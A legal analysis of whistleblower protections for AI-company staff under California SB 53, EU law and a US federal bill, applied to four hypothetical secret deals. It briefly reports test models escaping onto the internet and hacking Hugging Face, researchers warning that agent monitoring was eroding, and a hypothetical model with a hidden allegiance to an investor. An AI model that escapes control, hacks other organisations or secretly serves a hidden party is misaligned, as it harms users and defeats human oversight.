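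LawAI points out that the definition has some strange results. It excludes any cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large, and a model that would kill hundreds of people in separate incidents. A danger to 49 people is apparently not grave enough either. The limits also exclude most of the harm a side agreement is likely to do. For example, an agency that used a loosened model to track political opponents would itself be directing the model, and might never kill anybody.

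In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the hack triggered none of California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI announced it voluntarily. In August the company, which had once opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. If the legislature agreed, failing to do this monitoring would break state law, and employees could report it as a violation.

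SB 53 lets a covered employee report a catastrophic risk that has not yet hurt anybody, but some critics believe that the whistleblower protection mostly applies after harm has occurred. San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that employees have protection only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe, and its table comparing SB 53 with other laws marks reports made before harm occurs as unprotected. This confuses catastrophic risks with the "critical safety incidents" that companies must report, most of which involve actual harm by definition. An OpenAI safety engineer who watched the models escape could have argued for protection because the next escape might be far worse.

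Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the newspaper that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. That overstates the requirement, because an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the damage would be serious enough. But the threshold may well deter cautious employees, a concern she and LawAI share.

### Recipients, channels and contracts

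SB 53 protects reports to any "federal authority" but does not define the term. LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, both doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. Section 1102.5 partly fills this gap by protecting employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry, which should include a congressional committee. Under that section, however, the information must concern a violation of law, not just a danger.

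Employees can also call the state attorney general's whistleblower hotline. LawAI objects that these outside channels don't require confidentiality, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that existing law requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general may still pass a report to the federal government after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or national security, so a report about Agreement B could reach the government that signed the contract.

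Officials also may not know what to do with a report. Ganz and Koch cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The survey is weak evidence because Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, and Koch founded the group that ran it. They add that the attorney general's office has said it is hiring an AI expert.

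Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide an internal reporting channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except for any officer or director the employee accuses of wrongdoing. Without this exception, a chief executive who approved Agreement D would read the complaint about it. But the employee has to know whom to accuse, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. Identifying the reporter might not be hard if only a dozen people knew about the agreement.

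The rules on contracts are stronger. Under section 1107.1, a frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report that SB 53 protects. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a violation of law under section 1102.5. Neither rule mentions employment contracts in particular, so as worded they also cover a developer's contract with a customer. The retailer in Agreement A therefore could not insist on a clause that stopped the safety staff from going to the authorities. For other employees, section 1102.5 prohibits only a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports. A court might well treat a standard NDA as a policy, but the wording is less clear. Luskin adds that SB 53 still allows companies to require arbitration, which would move a retaliation dispute from a public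 court to a private hearing.

Section 1102.5 sets a small penalty for retaliation, up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which goes to the employee. That is slightly less than a typical Anthropic engineer earns in a week, based on pay figures cited by Gitau and colleagues. By comparison, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for publishing a false statement about its safety framework. The employee can also sue, and LawAI expects damages and court orders to deter companies more than the penalty does. Luskin is less confident because SB 53 provides for injunctions and legal fees but does not specify back pay or compensatory damages.

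### Federal exemptions and false statements

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The Assembly committee lists this exemption among changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. An amendment of 5 September 2025 added the exemption, about two months after the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as San Francisco Public Press points out. The timing does not establish who wanted it, and Wiener's office would not say who took part in the late changes. Luskin objects that lawful federal activity can be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

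The exemption covers risks from what the government does, so it may not cover a danger that the developer creates, for example by storing an unrestricted model where criminals could steal it. It also applies only to the federal government, so if the agency in Agreement B were a city police force or a foreign ministry, a covered employee could report a catastrophic risk from its use of the model.

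The rule that SB 53 gives way where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract could do more damage, because it applies to the whole act, including the whistleblower sections. Suppose Agreement B forbids the developer from letting any employee disclose its terms outside the agency. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from going to the state attorney general. On a literal reading, the federal contract prevails, so the two parties to a side agreement can exempt it from the law that would have let covered employees report it. A court might resist this reading, since SB 53 also calls for liberal interpretation in favour of its purposes. Section 1102.5 would still apply because it is not part of the act, but it covers only violations of law.

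SB 53's rules on honesty are more useful to whistleblowers. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers must also comply with their published safety frameworks and make no materially false statements about their compliance. These rules don't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a company with a secret contract that contradicts its framework would struggle to argue that its statements were reasonable. Even a lawful side agreement can therefore become reportable because of what the developer has told the public.

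In September 2026, the watchdog group Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, as it had committed to do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project could see this omission from outside, but if a developer broke a promise about a confidential deployment, probably only its staff and the customer would know. Any employee who reasonably believed that the developer had broken its framework could report it to the attorney general.

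Developers can also avoid the contradiction through redaction. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets or national security. It could therefore add an exception for a government customer and redact it. It would have to describe and justify the redaction, though only as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could at least request that text, and an employee could report that the redaction was unnecessary.

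SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report before it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and making a model available to a single outside customer counts as deployment. If the developer in Agreement B retrains its model for the agency, it may have to publish a report on the new version, including its intended uses. Relaxing a filter around the same model probably would not require a report. The act does not define a substantial modification and leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what qualifies.

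### The four agreements under California law

In the simplest case, Agreement A, any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the hidden payments break consumer protection law can report them to the FTC, the state attorney general or a superior, and section 1102.5 forbids retaliation. SB 53 adds only the contract rules for covered employees, because biased shopping advice falls far short of a catastrophic risk.

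Whether SB 53 covers a report about Agreement B depends on what the developer has published. Suppose its framework promises that safeguards against helping with biological weapons apply to every deployment, but the contract requires it to remove them for a federal agency. An employee could report both that the developer is not following its framework and that its public statements are false. The developer would probably reply that SB 53 does not apply because the contract strictly conflicts with the duty to follow the framework. That reply is weaker against the charge of making a false statement, because the contract requires the developer to remove the safeguards but does not require it to tell the public they are still in place. The developer could have fulfilled the contract and deleted the promise from its framework. An employee would therefore be safer reporting the false statement than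 the removal of the safeguards.

If the loosened refusals concern surveillance or propaganda instead, the framework probably doesn't cover them, since it deals with catastrophic risk. The employee would have to argue that the contract breaks some other law or makes the developer's usage policy deceptive to its customers, which is harder, particularly if the policy reserves a right to make exceptions. An engineer who objects to Agreement B because it threatens civil liberties therefore has much less protection than one who fears it could help someone build a biological weapon.

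For Agreement C, the developer could justify redactions on national security grounds and perhaps avoid even describing them. An employee might want to report only that a published statement is untrue, without revealing any of the agreement's terms, but in some cases even that would disclose classified information. State officials may not have the clearance to hear further details, and California cannot authorise anyone to share those details with them.

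Agreement D is reportable under section 1102.5 as deception of customers, like Agreement A. SB 53 might also apply, depending on how the investor arranged it. A framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, including by insiders. If the investor had persuaded a few engineers to alter the model without the company's approval, the developer might have broken its own framework. The change would be harder to call unauthorised if the chief executive had approved it. A covered employee might instead argue that a model with a hidden allegiance is evading its user's control, which is one of the three forms of catastrophic incident. The employee would still need to show how the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property, which is conceivable for a model that runs a bank's payments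 but not for an ordinary assistant.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Even a well-founded report loses SB 53's protection if it goes to the wrong recipient. This matters to the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, because Korbak and Balesni link the dismissals to their contact with outside safety organisations such as METR. When The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar responded, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams.

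On 8 October 2026 the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of a press report about new model designs that are harder to monitor. Wang, whom OpenAI accused over access to an executive's email, said she had clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told an executive. According to the letter, as quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

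In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had actually fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. He said the company gave its stated reason only orally and did not specify what he had told METR or when.

On 9 October, OpenAI repeated its accusation that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. In an internal memo that it shared with reporters, OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside safety auditors. It has not said publicly what the information was. As thezvi notes, an employer can have legal and ethical reasons to keep such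 details private, so OpenAI's silence does not show that the charge is false.

Neither California law protects a report to METR, which is not a public body and had no authority over the researchers. OpenAI had allowed METR to examine its internal records, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. That is relevant to whether he broke company policy, but it does not make METR a recipient covered by either law.

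The researchers' warnings inside OpenAI fit the law better. If Korbak told his superiors about the loss of monitoring and reasonably believed it created a danger of models escaping control on the scale SB 53 requires, his warnings were protected disclosures. If he showed that they probably contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information. A lawsuit could therefore force the company to produce the evidence it has kept private. The letter would not help him, because the three wrote it after OpenAI fired them.

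METR's staff have even less protection. Ganz and Koch report that the legislature cut protections for outside evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute, so a developer can use an NDA to stop an evaluator from telling a regulator about a danger it has found. A developer's employee who learned of Agreement B could safely report it to the attorney general if it broke the published framework, but if they told METR instead, the developer could dismiss them for it without breaking either California law.

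### The dispute over narrow definitions

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members, corporate officers and all employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to San Francisco Public Press. He argued that if too many people had the protections, a very high number might use them unfairly. He also took seriously the companies' concerns about protecting trade secrets and being drawn into public disputes. LawAI sees another advantage in the narrow definition because the people responsible for managing risks are likely to make better-informed reports.

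The drafters also had to produce a bill that Newsom would sign. He had vetoed the 2024 bill after pressure from 165 industry opponents. The committee lists many concessions by the legislature, which removed contractors, dropped independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty for developers from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups either opposed it or demanded further changes. A broader whistleblower section might have caused the whole bill to fail, including the publication duties that allow ordinary employees to report a developer for violating its framework.

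The critics reply that other industries already operate under broader laws. San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal protections in aviation, car manufacturing and railways, all of which cover contractors and reports of safety hazards that break no law. California's health care law also already protected reports about lawful but unsafe practices, though Wiener had described such protection as new. The experts Newsom convened had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties. The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, backed an early draft of SB 53 but called the later narrowing "concerning".

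Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is weaker because SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or within the company, not to the press, and it keeps covered employees' reports to the attorney general out of public records. Section 1102.5 lets every employee report crimes and violations of safety frameworks, so the narrow definition of covered employees mainly denies protection to people outside it who find a catastrophic but lawful danger. The worry about unfounded reports is fair, but the requirement of reasonable cause already addresses it.

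Some opponents thought that even the narrow protections went too far. The newsletter post *More on SB 53* called them a "layoff shield", on the grounds that a covered employee facing dismissal can ask a court to block it temporarily by showing reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, and that an appeal does not suspend the order. It also predicted that quarterly reports to the board would give lawyers evidence for lawsuits against directors. The protection is weaker than the post suggests. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that the developer retaliated, and the developer can still dismiss them for unrelated conduct. According to LawAI, employees who report legal violations under California's general law can already seek similar orders. The prediction about lawsuits is more plausible, but an investigator would need the same record of what directors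 knew if a board had quietly approved a side agreement.

A different proposal, in Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, would cover side agreements more directly by protecting reports to the government that a company has violated its public commitments. An employee could then report Agreement B for contradicting a published usage policy, without having to argue about catastrophic risk or consumer fraud. But companies that promised less would be exposed to fewer such reports. LawAI raised a related concern in its comments on the Californian experts' report, asking them to make clear that protection should not depend on a violation of company policy. The two positions are compatible because a law could protect reports of broken promises as well as reports of danger.

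### New York, Illinois and federal preemption

New York's general whistleblower law is more favorable to the engineer in Agreement B. It covers contractors and has no exemption for lawful federal activity. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can meet its test of a "substantial and specific danger." Employees are generally expected to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. New York relied on this existing protection instead of writing a special one for AI companies when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, in December 2025.

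Illinois has a similar general law. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, and it requires only a good-faith belief. An employee in either state could report a lawful but dangerous side agreement without having to work in a safety role or predict 50 casualties. But it would be hard to describe surveillance of political opponents as a danger to health or safety. The pending federal bill also has a broader danger standard than SB 53, but most people who now know about side agreements probably work in California.

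Congress could override part of what California has added through federal preemption, to which SB 53 explicitly yields. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations and threatening to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

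Ganz and Koch warn that a moratorium would take away insiders' ability to speak up. It would certainly threaten the protection for reports of catastrophic risk, the anonymous channel and the ban on gagging contracts, all of which apply only to AI developers. Section 1102.5 would probably survive, because it applies to every industry and does not regulate AI. But it protects only reports of lawbreaking, so it would cover less if developers no longer had to follow their safety frameworks or describe them truthfully. Agreements A and D would remain reportable as consumer deception, but an employee reporting Agreement B would lose the best argument that California law now offers.

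## The EU AI Act and the Whistleblower Directive

The European Union already had a general whistleblower law when it began to regulate AI, so it did not write a separate one for AI companies as California did. Its *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), or Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, consumer protection and privacy. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, covers companies that offer AI in the EU wherever they have their headquarters. Under Article 87 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, the Directive "shall apply" to reports of infringements of the Act and to the protection of the people who make them.

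The Directive gives whistleblowers stronger protection than California's laws in most respects. It sometimes protects people who go to the press, which SB 53 never does. But a report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive lists, so an employee who reports a dangerous but lawful side agreement usually has no claim.

### When the protection began

Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and amended the AI Act. It did not change Article 87 or its starting date, but it postponed the duties on "high-risk" AI systems. According to Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, these duties now begin in December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

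The AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply, so a company cannot yet breach them. If a maker of recruitment software secretly agreed to rank one staffing agency's candidates first, an employee who reported this today would have to find a breach of some other EU law. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the Act's bans, transparency rules and duties for general-purpose models continue to apply.

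Protection also depends on national law, because a directive binds governments and a worker generally cannot enforce it directly against a private employer. Germany added infringements of the AI Act to its whistleblower law's list of reportable breaches from 29 July, through an act published in its official gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). In a country that has not made this change, an employee could argue that Article 87 applies anyway, because it is part of a regulation and needs no national law to take effect. A court might accept that, but the rights themselves are in the Directive, which mostly phrases them as instructions to member states.

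In a 2025 guide to the two laws for a Future of Life Institute website, Koivula and Koch expected some countries to lag behind. They also cite a 2024 European Commission report, which found that several national laws needed better rules on what people can report and on protection against retaliation. An employee in Munich can therefore be more confident of the new protection than an employee in a country that has not yet amended its law.

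### The AI Office's tool and the Code of Practice

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which are models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. In November 2025 it opened an online channel for whistleblowers. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* web page, anyone with a professional connection to a company the Office supervises can submit a report. They can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their name. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

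For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning to users that the law did not yet protect them from retaliation if they broke an NDA by reporting a breach of the AI Act. Someone who used the tool in spring 2026 and lost their job that autumn may still have no claim, because they needed reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covered their report. They would have a better case if the conduct they reported also broke consumer or data protection law, which the Directive already covered.

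The Omnibus has since made the AI Office a more useful recipient of reports. The Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. It can demand documents from those developers, inspect their premises in the EU, copy their records and order them to preserve evidence. An employee who knows about a secret contract may therefore not need to copy it. They can tell the Office that the contract exists and roughly what it requires, and the Office can ask the company for the text.

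Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool opened, expected reports to national authorities to receive the strongest protection. The Directive formally gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection, but national authorities may be better able to help in a dispute with an employer. The choice of form also matters, because the AI Office has a separate tool for complaints about AI systems that does not accept anonymous complaints, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

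The European Commission also published a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers the "systemic" risks created by the most capable models, meaning large-scale dangers to things like public safety or fundamental rights. Companies that sign it promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples include telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

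Because these are only examples, a company could claim to have a healthy culture without following every one. The Omnibus also describes the AI Act's codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". A dismissed employee could cite the Code as evidence of what the company had promised, but would need the Directive, or the national law based on it, to win the job back.

### Who can report, and what

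The Directive's protection does not depend on an employee's role, as SB 53's does for reports of catastrophic risk. It covers employees, freelancers, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former staff, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects people who help with a report, and colleagues or relatives who could suffer at work because of it. Koivula and Koch note that only individuals count as helpers, so an organisation that supports whistleblowers has no protection of its own.

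The breach can also be in another organisation that the person deals with through work. Staff at an outside evaluator such as METR could therefore report a developer whose models they test, although SB 53 does not cover them. An employee of the retailer in Agreement A could also report the developer. This is particularly useful for side agreements, because staff at each party may know about the deal.

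To qualify for protection, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. They can report suspicions, attempts to hide a breach, and breaches that are very likely to happen. The Directive also covers conduct that obeys the wording of a law but defeats its purpose. This matters for side agreements because lawyers usually draft them and may have kept the terms just within the letter of the AI Act.

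### Internal reports, official reports and the press

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, give it to an impartial person or department, and tell the whistleblower within three months what they have done or plan to do. Employees can skip this channel and go straight to an authority. If they choose an authority that has no power over the matter, it must pass the report to one that does. An employee who is unsure whether Agreement A is a matter for the AI Office or a consumer regulator is therefore less likely to lose protection by reporting to the wrong one.

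Article 15 of the Directive sets out when a whistleblower may go public. The usual route is to report to an authority first and wait for it to act. For example, if an engineer in Paris tells the AI Office about Agreement D and the Office takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in a complicated case, the engineer can tell a newspaper and keep the Directive's protection. An internal report alone does not open this route, however badly the company handles it.

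The Right to Warn letter gives no test for when a reporting process has failed, and the Directive's deadline provides part of one. But the Directive does not define "appropriate action", so the engineer would be taking a risk by going public if the Office had looked into Agreement D and closed the case.

A whistleblower can go public without first reporting to the authorities if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also do so if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because the authority is itself involved. This second exception suits secret agreements with governments, because an employee who knew that a ministry had arranged an unlawful deal would have good reason not to report it to a regulator that answers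 to the same ministry. But Koivula and Koch warn that countries have implemented the rules on going public differently, often allowing it only as a last resort.

The Directive covers official reports and publication, but not telling an outside safety organisation in confidence. It therefore probably would not have protected the fired OpenAI researchers' contacts with METR, and California law did not protect them either.

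### NDAs, trade secrets and the burden of proof

Under Article 21, a person who makes a protected disclosure does not violate any restriction on disclosing information, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. This overrides NDAs. Article 21 also protects whistleblowers from lawsuits for defamation, breach of copyright and disclosure of trade secrets, and it applies to lawful public disclosures as well as official reports. The US immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only confidential disclosures.

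The necessity requirement still limits what an employee should hand over. To reveal that a retailer pays for recommendations, an account manager might need to disclose the clause on recommendations and the fact of payment, but probably not the developer's prices for unrelated services. The Directive protects an employee who copied a contract they were allowed to read, but not one who committed a crime to get it, such as hacking into a colleague's email.

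Article 24 provides that no agreement or company policy can waive these rights. The ban expressly covers agreements to arbitrate future disputes, which SB 53 still allows. Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders or tries to hinder a report, so a company could be fined for threatening to enforce an NDA even if the employee ignored the threat. An exit agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 could not lawfully stop a former employee in the EU from reporting a breach of the AI Act. It might still stop them from criticising a side agreement that broke no EU law.

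The Directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. A dismissed engineer only has to show that they made a protected disclosure and then lost their job, whereas SB 53 also requires them to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds" for the dismissal. This makes a large difference when only the company has the emails that would explain its decision.

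### AI Act duties that a side agreement could breach

None of these protections helps an employee who cannot identify a breach. The AI Act contains no general duty to publish side agreements or to treat all customers alike, so the employee must identify a more specific rule that the agreement breaks.

The ban on manipulation in Article 5 is the most obvious candidate. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if they seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Steering people with debts towards ruinous loans might meet that test, but persuading a shopper to buy a slightly worse kettle would not.

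The Omnibus added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans cover systems built for this purpose and ordinary systems that can foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards against it. This makes some safeguards compulsory, so if a developer secretly agreed to switch off the relevant safety filter for one customer, an employee could report the agreement as a breach of the AI Act without showing that anybody had misused the model.

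Article 50 requires developers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. A contract that gave a political party a version of the system whose output lacked these marks would probably breach this rule. But Article 50 does not require disclosure of who has paid for an assistant's advice or whose interests the assistant serves.

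Developers of general-purpose models must also keep up-to-date technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see. It must cover the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the main design choices, and what the model is designed to optimise for. A developer that had trained a model to favour an investor and left this out would be breaking the law, even if the model never harmed anyone. However, the documentation does not have to be public, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a side agreement's effects in a file that the AI Office might never request.

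Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. Signatories of the Code must assess risks including harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This scope is broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because it doesn't require a prediction of 50 casualties. A developer that loosened a model's refusals for one customer and ignored the change in its risk assessment might therefore be in breach.

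Side agreements can also break laws other than the AI Act. According to the text in ETO AGORA, the AI Act leaves EU consumer protection law unaffected. The Directive covers that law separately, along with data protection and competition law. But if an agreement breaks none of the rules in these areas, the Directive does not protect a person who reveals it, even if the agreement contradicts the developer's stated values.

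### Military use, national security and classified information

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that an organisation supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, with or without modification. This exclusion covers private companies as well as armies. A special version of a model for an intelligence service would normally fall outside the Act, so there would be no infringement of the Act to report.

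The word "exclusively" limits this exemption. If a police force used the same version for ordinary criminal investigations, the AI Act would apply to that use. The exemption also covers only AI systems, not the general-purpose models they are built on, so a developer that sells the same model to the public presumably still has to document it and assess its risks. It is unclear how far those duties extend to a secret military version.

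The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Koivula and Koch add that it is unclear whether employees could report risks from a model their company uses only internally. An engineer who found a hidden loyalty during training might therefore have no infringement to report yet. But the Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur, so the engineer could argue that a breach was very likely because the company was about to release the model.

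The Directive does not affect national laws on classified information, and this limit also applies to the release from liability in Article 21. An employee who reveals classified terms can therefore face prosecution even if the agreement breaks EU law. The Directive also preserves lawyer-client professional secrecy, so a company lawyer who drafted a side agreement may be no freer to report it than one in California.

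The Whistleblower Directive excludes reports about breaches of procurement rules that involve defence or security, unless EU legislation covers those rules. It lists the EU's directive on defence and security contracts among the laws whose breach people can report. An employee could therefore report that a defence ministry had illegally avoided competition when it bought an AI system. But procurement rules govern how a government chooses a supplier, so a ministry could follow them and still ask for a model that never refuses a request.

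### The four agreements under EU law

Agreement A is the easiest to report, mainly because of consumer law. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices forbid companies from misleading shoppers, and specifically ban search results that hide that a seller has paid for a higher ranking. A developer might argue that an assistant's advice is not a search result, but it would still have to explain why the hidden payment did not mislead anyone. Anyone who learned of the agreement through their work at either company could report it.

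For Agreement B, much depends on which agency used the model. If an American agency used the loosened model only in the United States, the AI Act would probably not apply to that version. If a European intelligence service used it exclusively for national security, the military and security exemption would apply. A report about a police force, a tax office or a migration agency has a better chance of qualifying for protection, but the employee would still have to show that the loosened refusals led to a breach. Helping the police predict who will commit crimes purely from personality profiles could count as a breach, because the AI Act bans such predictions.

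European data protection law also helps if the agency uses the model to track political opponents, a case that California's laws handle badly. The tracking would involve processing data about people's political opinions, which EU law tightly restricts, so an employee could report it as a breach of privacy law without describing it as a danger to health or safety. The employee could not do this if the tracking counted as national security work, which EU data protection law does not cover. An agency that wanted to keep the agreement secret would have a reason to describe the tracking that way.

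Agreement C is almost entirely beyond the reach of EU law. Its classification suggests a national security purpose, which may take the system outside the AI Act, and the employee has no immunity for revealing the terms. Even a regulator that received a lawful report might struggle to check it. Under the German act published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, AI supervisory authorities generally cannot collect data from public bodies if doing so would endanger sources or classified information, although the act allows exceptions in individual cases.

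EU law covers Agreement D better than any American law discussed so far. An employee could report that the technical documentation conceals what the model is designed to do, or that the developer has left manipulation out of its risk assessment or is misleading its customers. They would not need to show that anyone had died or lost money. The Directive would also protect a non-executive director or another shareholder who found out about the agreement through their role in the company. This matters because the board might learn of an investor's private arrangement with the chief executive before any engineer did.

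### Staff in the United States

The AI Act applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe, but the Directive does not necessarily protect their American staff. The Directive has no explicit rule about where a whistleblower must live or work. Koivula and Koch write that EU law must govern the professional relationship for the Directive to apply. On their reading, it covers people of any citizenship who work in the EU under a foreign contract or elsewhere under an EU contract. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract would normally not be covered.

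That engineer can still use the AI Office's tool, since the Commission asks only for a professional connection to the company. But if the company identified and dismissed them, they would probably have to rely on American law. California's section 1102.5 covers reports of breaches of federal, state and local law, so a breach of the AI Act alone would not be enough. SB 53 does not protect reports to a regulator in Brussels. An American court would probably also judge the NDA under American law, without applying Article 21.

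The engineer would be safer reporting the same facts to an American authority if the conduct also broke American law. For Agreement A, this could mean telling the FTC about the deception and leaving someone else to report the European breach. OpenAI's policy allows staff to contact regulators without telling the company first, and the Code's example of non-retaliation is not limited to workers in Europe. The policy and the Code might embarrass a company that dismissed the engineer, but neither gives the engineer a clear right to sue.

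A colleague in Dublin or Paris who learned about the agreement through work could report it to the AI Office with the Directive's full protection. But if the engineer in San Francisco had told the colleague about it, the company might dismiss the engineer for sharing confidential information with someone who did not need to know it.

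## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and other US federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed, would give wider protection to an American engineer who learned of a side agreement. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill, S. 1792, on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The same day, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the same text in the House as H.R. 3460 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

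The U.S. Senate's version of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) forbids employers to retaliate against people who report certain kinds of problems to certain recipients. It is only a few pages long and sets no rules for building or selling AI. It does not override state law, so an employee in California could still use SB 53 and section 1102.5.

### Who could report, and to whom

The bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work. It has no threshold for revenue or computing power, so it would cover a hospital that uses AI as well as a company that develops it. The retailer's staff in Agreement A would have the same rights as the developer's. Protection doesn't depend on job title, so an account manager who negotiated a secret contract would have as much protection as a safety engineer.

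They could report to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The bill explicitly includes members of Congress, while SB 53 leaves unclear whether they count. The bill doesn't say that the agency must be federal, so a state attorney general might qualify, though Gitau and colleagues think Congress should add state officials to the list. It is less clear whether a regulator in Brussels would qualify, and an engineer would be unwise to rely on being protected for reporting to one.

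An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The company could not require private arbitration first, although it can under SB 53.

Before suing under the bill, a worker must complain to the department. These complaints follow the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which gives workers 90 days to file. The bill's six-year limit, which Legal 500 contrasts with the three years that federal employees generally have under the Whistleblower Protection Act, applies only to lawsuits. Unless Congress clarifies the deadlines, a dismissed engineer who relied on the six-year limit might lose the claim.

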